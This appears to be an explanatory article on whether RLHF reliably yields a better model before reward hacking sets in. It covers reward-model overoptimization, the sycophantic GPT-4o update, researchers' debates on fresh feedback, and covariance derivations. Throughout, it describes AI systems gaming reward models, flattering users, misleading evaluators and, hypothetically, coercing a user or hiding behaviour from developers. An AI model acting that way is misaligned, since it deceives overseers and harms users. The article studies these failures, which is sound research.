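# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reliably produce a reasonable language model before reward hacking sets in?

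## What does it mean to get a reasonable policy before reward hacking?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm then adjusts the language model so that the second network scores its responses higher. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application to text, and in 2022 OpenAI used the method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

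The score only approximates human judgement, and a long search for high scores tends to find outputs where the approximation is poor. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the usual expectation that too much training against a flawed scoring system eventually lowers a model's actual quality while its scores go up. Many practitioners assume that training produces a useful model before this happens, and that they can stop there.

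### The pipeline on one prompt

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints its models' summaries of Reddit posts next to human ratings, which makes them a convenient example. In one post, a 20-year-old woman with two jobs says she forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts with that boss this week, and she asks how to make amends. The post is the prompt, *x*, and a summary of it is a response, *y*. The language model is a policy, a rule π(*y*|*x*) that gives a probability to every possible response.

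Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that can already predict text from a large corpus trains further on examples written by people. Here the examples are summaries that Reddit users attached to their own posts. The fine-tuned model can summarise, but it makes mistakes. For the post about the missed schedule, the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters incorrectly wrote that the woman was now down for the wrong week, and its summary got 3 out of 7. This fine-tuned model becomes the reference model, and RL starts from it.

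Next, a human labeller compares two summaries of the same post and picks the better one, which is often much easier than writing an ideal summary (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

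A reward model then learns to reproduce these choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers response *y*<sub>w</sub> to response *y*<sub>l</sub>:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

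Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over the dataset *D* of comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a labeller prefers a correct summary of the schedule post to the false one. If the reward model scores the correct summary one point higher, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss on the pair is 0.31. If it scores the false summary one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

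In the last stage the policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

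The first part is the proxy reward, so called because it stands in for true quality, which is what the developer wants. The second is the KL penalty. KL distance, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

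The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely write. The developer sets the penalty's weight, β, and a large value keeps the policy close to the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model had seen in training.

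Best-of-*n* involves no training: the developer draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give its KL distance as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 6 for a thousand samples. RL typically reaches a much larger KL distance. They also warn against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across different methods. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor true quality, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

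The pipeline worked on the schedule post. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback correctly wrote that the woman was not on the schedule, and its summary scored 5 out of 7.

### Checkpoints, and why the two curves can part

During a run, the training software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete policy that a developer could release, and "stopping early" means releasing one from before the end of the run. The developer can plot the proxy reward of every checkpoint with almost no extra effort. Measuring true quality requires new human judgements, so in most runs developers measure it rarely or estimate it with a stronger scorer.

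The two can diverge because the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons between fairly ordinary responses. Its errors can be small but systematic. When labellers made small edits that improved a summary and also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A bias towards length hardly matters when the reward model ranks two summaries of similar length, but it matters more under RL, which raises the probability of whatever increases the reward, including padding.

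*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A reference model can produce three responses, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature, and the rare response has enough of that feature to score highest. Between the two common responses, the better one still scores higher, so a developer who checked the reward on ordinary samples would find it informative. For this kind of objective, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Average acceptability under the reference model is 0.743. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the rare response approaches 1 and average acceptability approaches 0.4, even though the proxy reward rises throughout.

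Reward hacking in a real language model can produce strange text. Stiennon and colleagues published summaries from a policy trained with RL against an early reward model until it reached a KL distance of 250. The summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics all followed the same misspelt template, in which somebody "stubbornly" delays or refuses something and the text ends with a plea for help. They still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

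Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, by the same measure. In reward hacking, Lambert observes, the model improves at the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Testing the model on held-out prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

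### Three claims in one sentence

"RLHF gives you a reasonable model before reward hacking sets in" can mean three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

One is the existence claim that some checkpoint in the run has higher true quality than the reference model. A reasonable policy, meaning a checkpoint that beats the reference model and shows no gross degeneration, satisfies only this claim. The way to test it is a blind comparison between checkpoints and the reference model on prompts that neither trained on. Comparing checkpoints with a weaker model overstates the gain. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, but part of that gain came from supervised fine-tuning. Its 73.4% win rate against their supervised baseline is more informative. Comparisons also need to account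 for surface features such as length, which Stiennon and colleagues found explained about a third of the gap between their largest feedback-trained and supervised models. The remaining gain was still substantial.

These results show that an early gain is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it is reliable, because published models mostly come from runs that worked. Reliability is the share of runs, across reward models, tasks and random seeds, in which some checkpoint beats the reference model. The best of fifty noisy evaluations will look better than the reference model by luck alone, so the best-scoring checkpoint needs a second test on new prompts.

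A selection claim is the stronger claim that the developer can find the good checkpoint with the measurements available at the time. Testing it requires fixing a rule in advance, such as "take the highest reward-model score" or "stop when a held-out evaluation declines", and comparing the checkpoint it picks with the best one in the run. The proxy reward is a poor guide once RL is maximising it, because it may keep rising long after quality has peaked. It can be useful before RL. Ouyang and colleagues chose among supervised models by reward-model score, and found that extra epochs of training which raised that score also raised human ratings. *EvalStop* (2026) reports that downstream evaluations were a better signal than reward-model score for deciding when to end a run. That result comes from a simulator with well-behaved random noise, so it is better evidence for the principle than for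 how often the rule would work in practice.

Another criterion is adequacy, which means that the checkpoint is good enough to use. A checkpoint can beat the reference model and still be inadequate, so adequacy has to be measured in absolute terms, with error rates, safety tests and trials on the intended task. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement, but a model with that error rate is still unusable for summarising medical records. Ouyang and colleagues list failures to follow instructions, invented facts and long, hedged answers to simple questions among the model's remaining faults.

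Either claim can be true without the other. A run may contain an excellent checkpoint that nobody can identify, or a developer may reliably pick the best checkpoint from a run in which none is worth releasing. The reference model may also be adequate already, in which case a failed run wastes only compute.

### Four ways a run goes wrong

People loosely call almost any disappointing training run "reward hacking." Four failures should have separate names because they look different when plotted against training steps and have different remedies.

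| Failure | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimization | Keeps rising | Rises to a peak, then falls |
| Collapse | Usually falls suddenly | Falls suddenly at about the same time |
| Reward that misses the goal from the first step | Rises | Flat or falling from the start |
| Misled evaluators | Rises | Appears to rise; a better measurement would show it flat or falling |

The practitioners' assumption describes overoptimization. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example in which a model was trained on medical questions with a grader that scored responses against a checklist. At first the proxy and a separate "gold" score rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%; by step 600 the gap between them was 44 points. So the run had a better checkpoint than its last one, though that checkpoint may or may not have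 been adequate. Overoptimization requires a decline in true quality. A widening gap is not enough, because true quality may still be rising, only more slowly than the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. In the definition that Lambert quotes, the true objective first gets better and then gets worse. This definition includes the early gain, so a writer who uses it cannot cite overoptimization as evidence that the gain occurs.

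In a collapse, training breaks and outputs degenerate into repetition or noise, often with a jump in KL distance. Lambert notes that a very large KL distance can indicate a bug or a broken model. The cause may be the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, kept the network that estimates future reward separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy early in training. A model that repeats one word may have collapsed, or it may have found a word that the reward model scores highly. Distinguishing these cases requires checking the proxy reward as well as the text.

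Some training runs have no good period to stop in. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward that turned out to favour the look of legal writing. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 and accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL distance was still below 0.01. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Three early checkpoints on 84 questions cannot rule out a brief gain before step 15, but a gain that short would be of little use. Because the reward was not a model of human preferences, the case shows that this pattern exists but not how common it is in RLHF proper.

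*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which an imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement, or a decline followed by a recovery. A proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every response still ranks them all correctly, so it does no harm. If a recovery would follow the decline, a developer who stopped at the first sustained decline would miss a better model.

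The hardest failure to see is one that misleads evaluators, because the plot still looks good. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, which draws on OpenAI's own account, the training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline tests looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Stiennon and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in an earlier project on learning from human preferences, whose summaries were good by the labellers' standards but fairly poor by the researchers'. In response, they gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and continually checked agreement,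 until labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

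## What do researchers disagree about?

Few researchers doubt that a policy will exploit a fixed reward model if training goes on long enough. Researchers disagree about how much useful training comes first, whether new human feedback can extend it, and how much harm the exploitation does.

### A few hundred or a few thousand steps

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that a developer can train for a few hundred or a few thousand steps before the model learns to game the reward model. In his example, an assistant starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the", and the reward model rates these answers as excellent. Nothing in the reward model's training data resembles this text, so the score means little. The developer can add the bad answers to that data, but Karpathy expects the model to find a different exploit next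 time.

Karpathy blames the kind of reward, and calls the reward model "just a vibe check". In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he asks how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports that he contrasts such tasks with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played against itself until it outperformed the top human players. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was its actual goal, so it had no gap between proxy and goal to exploit.

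Karpathy still regards RLHF as a net benefit, which makes sense only if the steps before the exploit improve the model, so his claim implies both a useful early period and a hard limit. But his claim is a practitioner's rule of thumb. It also measures training in steps, which is a poor unit because one step with a large learning rate can change a policy more than many steps with a small one. The medical run in *Rubric Dropout* peaked within his range, while accuracy in the legal run in *Better Call Reward* fell well before that range. Neither run used a reward model trained on human comparisons, so they are only a rough check on his claim.

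His later criticism extends beyond RLHF. The Decoder reports that he finds RL reward functions in general "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, but still considers RL an improvement on supervised fine-tuning alone. Lambert also treats over-optimization as a recurrent problem in RL. Developers can therefore expect it eventually, but its recurrence doesn't settle whether a good checkpoint comes first.

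*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) discusses reward hacking, the difficulty of RL itself, and the problems of training a reward model and a policy together. It separates problems that better methods might solve from limitations of the approach. But it doesn't estimate how often each failure happens, so a reader could accept that all of them are possible and still expect most well-run training to produce a good checkpoint.

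### Can human feedback keep up?

Karpathy doubts that patching the reward model helps for long. Adam Gleave, who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, and Euan McLean argued this more generally in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many proposals for making AI safe use one machine learning system to help train another, as RLHF does. If the helper has weaknesses, the main system can score higher by exploiting them than by doing the task.

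Gleave and McLean rate this risk as high for RL on a learned reward model, because the policy is trained to raise the reward model's score. They rate it as low to medium for imitation learning, where the model only has to match human examples, but imitation levels off at around human performance. People can correct the reward model during training, but Gleave and McLean warn of a significant risk that the policy will find exploits faster than people can correct them.

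Much of their evidence comes from deliberate attacks. Gleave and his collaborators trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The result shows that a system can be excellent on average and still have severe weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, where the policy starts as a model trained on ordinary text and a KL penalty limits how far it moves from that model.

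Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disputed the conclusion in a 2023 exchange with Gleave. If a policy learns to pad its responses because padding raises its score, labellers see the padded responses among the samples they compare and mark them down, and the reward model learns to do the same. If the policy then finds another exploit, the next round of labels corrects it. Greenblatt's argument requires the reward model to be right, on average, about the responses the current policy writes, not about every possible response. Each round of feedback allows a little more training.

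On this view, RLHF is fault tolerant because a developer can make up for a weak reward model by collecting more human data. Greenblatt thought the amount of data needed was falling as models grew. He said his argument holds only if the policy cannot fool the people giving the feedback.

Gleave agreed that the reward model only has to work near the current policy, but said that existing reward models didn't do even that. He also thought the need for extra data could be a serious problem. The number of labels might grow only linearly if the reward model generalised well from each correction, but exponentially if people had to point out most exploits individually. The developer might then as well discard the reward model and train directly on human ratings. Training other systems on deliberate attacks had made them more robust but still left them vulnerable, and Gleave saw no reason for the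 accidental version in RLHF to work better.

He was more worried about tasks beyond human ability. He suggested that RLHF works quickly when it only has to bring out a skill the pretrained model already has. Teaching a model to do something much better than any person would take many more RL steps, and people could not supply fresh comparisons fast enough to keep up. The developer would then rely on the reward model for too long, and the policy would hack it. Another participant disagreed, arguing that predicting human writing well may require a model to be more capable than the writers. Bringing out existing skills could then be enough to exceed human performance.

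Greenblatt and the researcher he disagreed with both expected a fixed reward model to fail eventually, but they differed over whether people could update it quickly enough. Greenblatt said that long training without new human data looked "probably hopeless" unless something like a very strong KL penalty constrained the policy. Neither said how many comparisons a run would need, though later experiments with fresh feedback can help answer that.

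In a later exchange, Gleave said he had moved towards Greenblatt's framing of the problem. He now expected ordinary RLHF with repeated feedback to work, given enough data and some tuning. At worst, the policy would keep jumping from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought RLHF might look more reliable than it is, because it is finicky and people mostly see the tasks on which it succeeded. It might work badly on some tasks, perhaps because the pretrained model has no good representation of them, and companies would have a commercial reason to train on those tasks anyway, with worse proxies.

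Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, sided with Greenblatt for low-stakes settings, in which no single bad response does much damage. If a summariser exploits its reward model on one post in a thousand, average quality hardly changes, but that error rate would be too high for a monitor that has to stop one catastrophic action.

Greenblatt also suggested avoiding the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the human comparisons. Gleave suspected that DPO would only make the problem implicit, since its training objective comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. He was not confident about this, and proposed testing it with an experiment like the one Gao and colleagues had run.

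### Two meanings of reward hacking

Part of the exchange was about terminology. Gleave had listed several ways RLHF could fail. Labellers might reward the wrong thing because the policy had fooled them, or the reward model might mispredict what labellers would say. A capable policy might also pursue a goal other than the reward.

Greenblatt typically used "reward hacking" to mean fooling the labellers, and described a reward model's mistakes as poor sample efficiency. Gleave used the term to mean exploiting the reward model and would not apply it to fooling people. He reasoned that in RLHF the reward comes from the reward model, and people only supply the data it learns from.

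The two failures call for different responses. More labels will correct the reward model if a policy pads its summaries and labellers dislike the padding. But if labellers believe a policy's confident falsehoods, more labels from the same people will reinforce the behaviour. Greenblatt's claim that RLHF tolerates errors covers the padding but not the falsehoods. Both count as reward hacking if it is defined as any gain in proxy reward that doesn't improve true quality, so evidence that fresh feedback fixes reward-model errors does not show that it fixes reward hacking in general.

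### What early researchers expected

Some of the researchers who developed or defended RLHF never expected it to be dependable on its own. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI, has written that he expected simple versions of learning from human evaluations to run into difficulties and possibly fail completely, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions and a model might behave well until it could cause serious harm. He wanted to get a basic method working first, partly because most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

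Christiano also thinks that people overestimate how much RLHF changes a model compared with other ways of training it. He described a modest difference between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which used supervised tuning, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. ChatGPT also had a new interface and was easier to use, so its popularity doesn't show how much RLHF contributed. InstructGPT's win rate against its supervised baseline is better evidence of a gain from RLHF.

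In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Shlegeris (2022) describes RLHF with unaided human judges as a baseline, roughly what a developer would do without trying very hard to make a powerful system safe. He argues that judges who can't tell whether an action is good can't train a model to take good actions, and that judges who are wrong will train it to deceive them. Even perfect feedback might not expose a model that was waiting for an opportunity to seize power. He still expects good safety plans to include RLHF. These concerns are compatible with RLHF producing a useful chatbot early in training, because Christiano and Shlegeris were asking whether the method would be adequate for far more powerful systems.

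Commenters on Shlegeris's post also debated whether RL does more damage than filtering a model's answers, as best-of-*n* does. In ordinary text, answers that sound well reasoned are more likely to be right. David Dalrymple argued that RL tends to break this connection, because it can make answers sound better without making them more accurate. Filtering preserves more of the connection because it leaves the model unchanged. Shlegeris replied that, in the ideal case, RL with a KL penalty should reweight the model's original answers towards those that score well. He saw no general reason for this to be worse than best-of-*n*.

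Lawrence Chan gave an example in which RL would be worse than filtering. In it, a model is equally likely to write any of a million and one sentences. A million are ordinary, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one is adversarial, with a reward of 100,000. If we filter by keeping only samples that score above 99, about one in 10,000 of those we keep will be the adversarial sentence. For the optimal KL-penalised policy to write that sentence as rarely, the penalty's weight β would have to be about 21,700. The policy would then be less than half a percent more likely to write the best ordinary sentence than the worst, so it would have learned almost nothing. Capping rewards at 100 largely removes the problem. Whether RL is worse than filtering thus depends partly on how large the reward model's rare errors are.

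### Is reward hacking harmless if it produces gibberish?

An assistant that answers every question with "The the the" is useless, but it seems unlikely to be dangerous. Greenblatt made a broader argument for not worrying much about reward-model errors. He reasoned that a policy doesn't need to be clever to exploit a reward model, so the problem should appear early, while models are still weak, and companies would lose money if they didn't fix it. He expected the failures to be benign, reducing productivity somewhat but doing no other harm.

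Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of this in a later discussion of David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposals for AI that learns from experience. He agreed that strong optimization against an RLHF reward model, without a KL penalty, makes a language model print something like "bean bean bean". But he was worried about agents that very skillfully pursue a badly chosen reward. In his example, an AI forces its user to do endless cardio training under threat of death and collects high reward throughout. The reward function rewards exactly what the AI is doing, so nothing has broken down. The person he was debating conceded that he had been ignoring such cases.

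Byrnes's example is hypothetical, but milder exploits can also look competent. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself in front of a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also produced fluent replies. Researchers dispute a much-cited experiment on models that learn to mislead human evaluators, but even without it, these examples show that reward hacking need not produce gibberish. Developers are also more likely to catch and fix gibberish, so the exploits that reach a released model will tend to read well.

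Byrnes thought people could prevent many of these failures by withholding reward until they were sure they wouldn't regret giving it. For instance, they could wait a year to check that an AI had earned its money honestly. He expected this to work until the AI could seize control of the reward. It would not work for AI safety research, where experts often can't agree on which arguments are correct. His opponent objected that relying on human grading would be slow and sacrifice most of the value of automation.

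Gleave also worried that rewarding an exploit for a time, even if developers later corrected it, might train some part of the model to work against them, and that the correction might teach that part to hide better. Greenblatt saw no reason why brief periods of exploitation would much affect a model's behavior elsewhere. Gleave later said that he found either outcome plausible and that his other concerns did not depend on this one. Neither cited an experiment on the question.

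### The factual questions

Several of these disagreements depend on things that researchers could measure:

- With a fixed reward model, how often does true quality rise above that of the reference model, and how far has the policy moved when quality peaks? Karpathy's claim implies that the rise is usual, but his step counts don't transfer from one run to another.
- How many new comparisons does it take to keep a reward model accurate on the current policy's responses? Greenblatt expects the number to fall as models improve. Gleave expects it to rise sharply when the task is to exceed human ability.
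- Can labellers recognise an exploit when they see one? If they can't, collecting more of their judgements will not correct it.
- After developers train an exploit away, does the policy behave worse on other tasks than one that never learned it? Gleave's concern about lasting effects requires that it does, at least sometimes.

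## Why would quality rise before it falls, and when would it fall from the start?

Karpathy's rule of thumb assumes that quality rises at first. A short calculation shows that it does if, among the reference model's own responses to a prompt, the better ones tend to score higher. The calculation assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which real runs only approximate.

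### The optimum is a reweighted reference model

Fix a prompt, and let *t* = 1/β, so that a weak KL penalty means a large *t*. The optimal policy described earlier is then

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

The policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score, then divides by *Z*(*t*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. At *t* = 0 the policy is the reference model. If one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other are 2.7 times what they were under the reference model at *t* = 10, and 148 times at *t* = 50.

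*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives *r*(*y*) in terms of π<sub>*t*</sub>, and substituting that into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π<sub>*t*</sub> is the unique optimum.

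### The covariance condition

Let *u*(*y*) be the true quality of a response. As *t* increases, a response becomes more probable if it scores above the current average and less probable if it scores below:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\pi_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big)$$

Multiplying by *u*(*y*) and adding up over all responses gives the rate of change of average quality:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(u, r)$$

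The covariance is positive when responses with above-average scores tend to have above-average quality. At *t* = 0 it depends only on the reference model's outputs, and its sign determines whether quality rises or falls first. Later it depends on the changing outputs of the current policy, and quality stops rising when the covariance reaches zero. Replacing quality *u* with the proxy reward *r* turns the covariance into the variance of *r*, which is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls even if quality does.

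Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for any measurable feature of a response, including agreement with a user's false belief. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the identity to a set of difficult cases, whose share of the distribution grows whenever membership in the set covaries positively with the score.

The starting covariance between quality and reward should be positive. Suppose the reward is true quality plus an error, *r* = *u* + *e*. Then Cov(*u*, *r*) = Var(*u*) + Cov(*u*, *e*), and Var(*u*) is positive unless every response is equally good. If the errors are uncorrelated with quality, the sum stays positive however large they are. Quality falls from the start only if the reward model overrates bad responses, or underrates good ones, by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality.

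The calculation also gives the size of the early gain. For small *t*, the KL distance is about *t*²Var(*r*)/2, so the gain in quality is about

$$\rho\,\sigma_u\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between quality and score and σ<sub>*u*</sub> is the standard deviation of quality, both under the reference model. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves begin with the same square-root rise. A proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives σ<sub>*u*</sub>√(2KL) as an upper limit on the gain when quality is normally distributed, which corresponds to a perfect correlation.

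The relevant correlation is between reward score and quality across responses to the same prompt. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely responses with quality 0.9 and 0.8, and a hard prompt has two with quality 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model gives the easy pair scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and the hard pair 0.2 and 0.3, so it ranks both pairs the wrong way round. Across all four responses, quality and score have a correlation of 0.95 because the reward model gives higher scores to responses to the easy prompt, but training would still make the policy worse on both prompts.

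*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with true reward under the starting policy, and counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below a level such as the starting policy's. But a correlation pooled across prompts does not guarantee that true reward will rise early in training. The average of the correlations within each prompt is closer to what a developer needs, though the exact condition for an early gain uses covariances, which give more weight to prompts where rewards differ more between responses.

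### The same hack at 2% and at 30%

The three-response example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows a gain followed by a loss. The original gives the two ordinary responses small spurious scores of 0.2 and 0.3. Setting both to zero simplifies the arithmetic:

| Response | True quality *u* | Spurious score *s* | Reward *r* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*s* |
|---|---|---|---|
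| Good | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Hack | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |

In one hypothetical case, the reference model produces the good response 49% of the time, the mediocre response 49% and the hack 2%. In another, with the same qualities and reward, it produces them 35%, 35% and 30% of the time.

| *t* | Hack's share, from 2% | Proxy reward | True quality | Hack's share, from 30% | Proxy reward | True quality |
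|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.454 | 0.743 | 30% | 0.507 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.525 | 0.818 | 67% | 0.598 | 0.553 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.559 | 0.780 | 86% | 0.625 | 0.469 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.626 | 0.471 | 99% | 0.639 | 0.404 |

When the hack is rare, training mostly moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. Quality peaks at 0.819 near *t* = 11, when the hack's share has reached 10%. By then the mediocre response has little probability left, and the hack is gaining probability from the good response. Quality drops below its starting level at about *t* = 24. When the hack starts at 30%, quality falls from the start because the hack's growth outweighs the improvement among ordinary responses.

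The covariance between quality and score is half the average product of the differences in quality and score between two independently drawn responses, so we can calculate it pair by pair. When the hack makes up 2% of responses, the pair of good and mediocre responses contributes +0.013 and the pairs containing the hack contribute −0.001. When the hack makes up 30%, the contributions are +0.0066 and −0.0111, so the covariance is negative. If the good and mediocre responses remain equally common, the covariance turns negative when the hack's share reaches about 20%.

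A high starting correlation between quality and reward predicts that quality will rise at first, but not for how long. In the 2% case the correlation is 0.82, which would look excellent in a validation report. The length of the gain depends on rare, high-scoring responses that barely affect the starting correlation. If the hack were a hundred times rarer, quality would peak later, at about *t* = 28, and reach 0.895. A developer can estimate the starting covariance before training by sampling several responses per prompt and having people rate them. But 50 samples would have a 36% chance of containing no example of a 2% hack.

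KL distance does not distinguish the two cases. At *t* = 10, the policy's distance from the reference model is 0.32 in the 2% case and 0.38 in the 30% case, but quality has risen by 0.075 in the first and fallen by 0.092 in the second. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that is already near the starting model. When quality falls from the start, changing β does not help, because it only selects another point on the same curve, and the best point on that curve is the reference model itself.

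A bad habit can already be common in a reference model. Under the starting condition, a feature that a response either has or lacks becomes more common if responses with it score higher on average than responses without it. Shapira and colleagues applied this test to agreement with users' false beliefs and found that reward models scored agreement higher than correction on a nontrivial fraction of prompts in benchmark datasets. On those prompts, the ideal policy becomes more sycophantic from the first increase in *t*. A run can therefore improve on average while getting steadily worse on some prompts, which the average curve will not show.

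They also show that the size of the shift depends on how uncertain the reference model is. If its responses agree with a false belief half the time, the reward can change its behaviour a great deal. If they almost never agree, reweighting has little effect unless the rare agreeing responses score extremely high. For the same reason, sycophancy can fall at first and then rise if corrections score higher on average but a few agreeing responses have the highest scores of all.

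### Which curves are possible

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to classify every curve that stronger optimization can produce. They study best-of-*n* and related methods that select among samples, but their main theorem also covers the exponential reweighting. It requires that stronger optimization always shift the odds towards higher-scoring responses, and that true quality be bounded. They conclude that average quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which leaves four shapes:

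- steady improvement
- improvement followed by decline, which they call reward hacking
- decline followed by improvement, which they call reward grokking
- immediate decline

Their theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose a reference model has four possible responses, with proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The first has a probability of about 0.99, the second 0.01, the third one in a million and the fourth one in a trillion. As *t* grows, each response in turn becomes the most likely. Average quality starts at 0.01, rises to 0.83 near *t* = 7, falls to 0.17 near *t* = 11.5 and rises again to 0.90 near *t* = 16. This example satisfies the theorem's conditions, but average quality changes direction twice.

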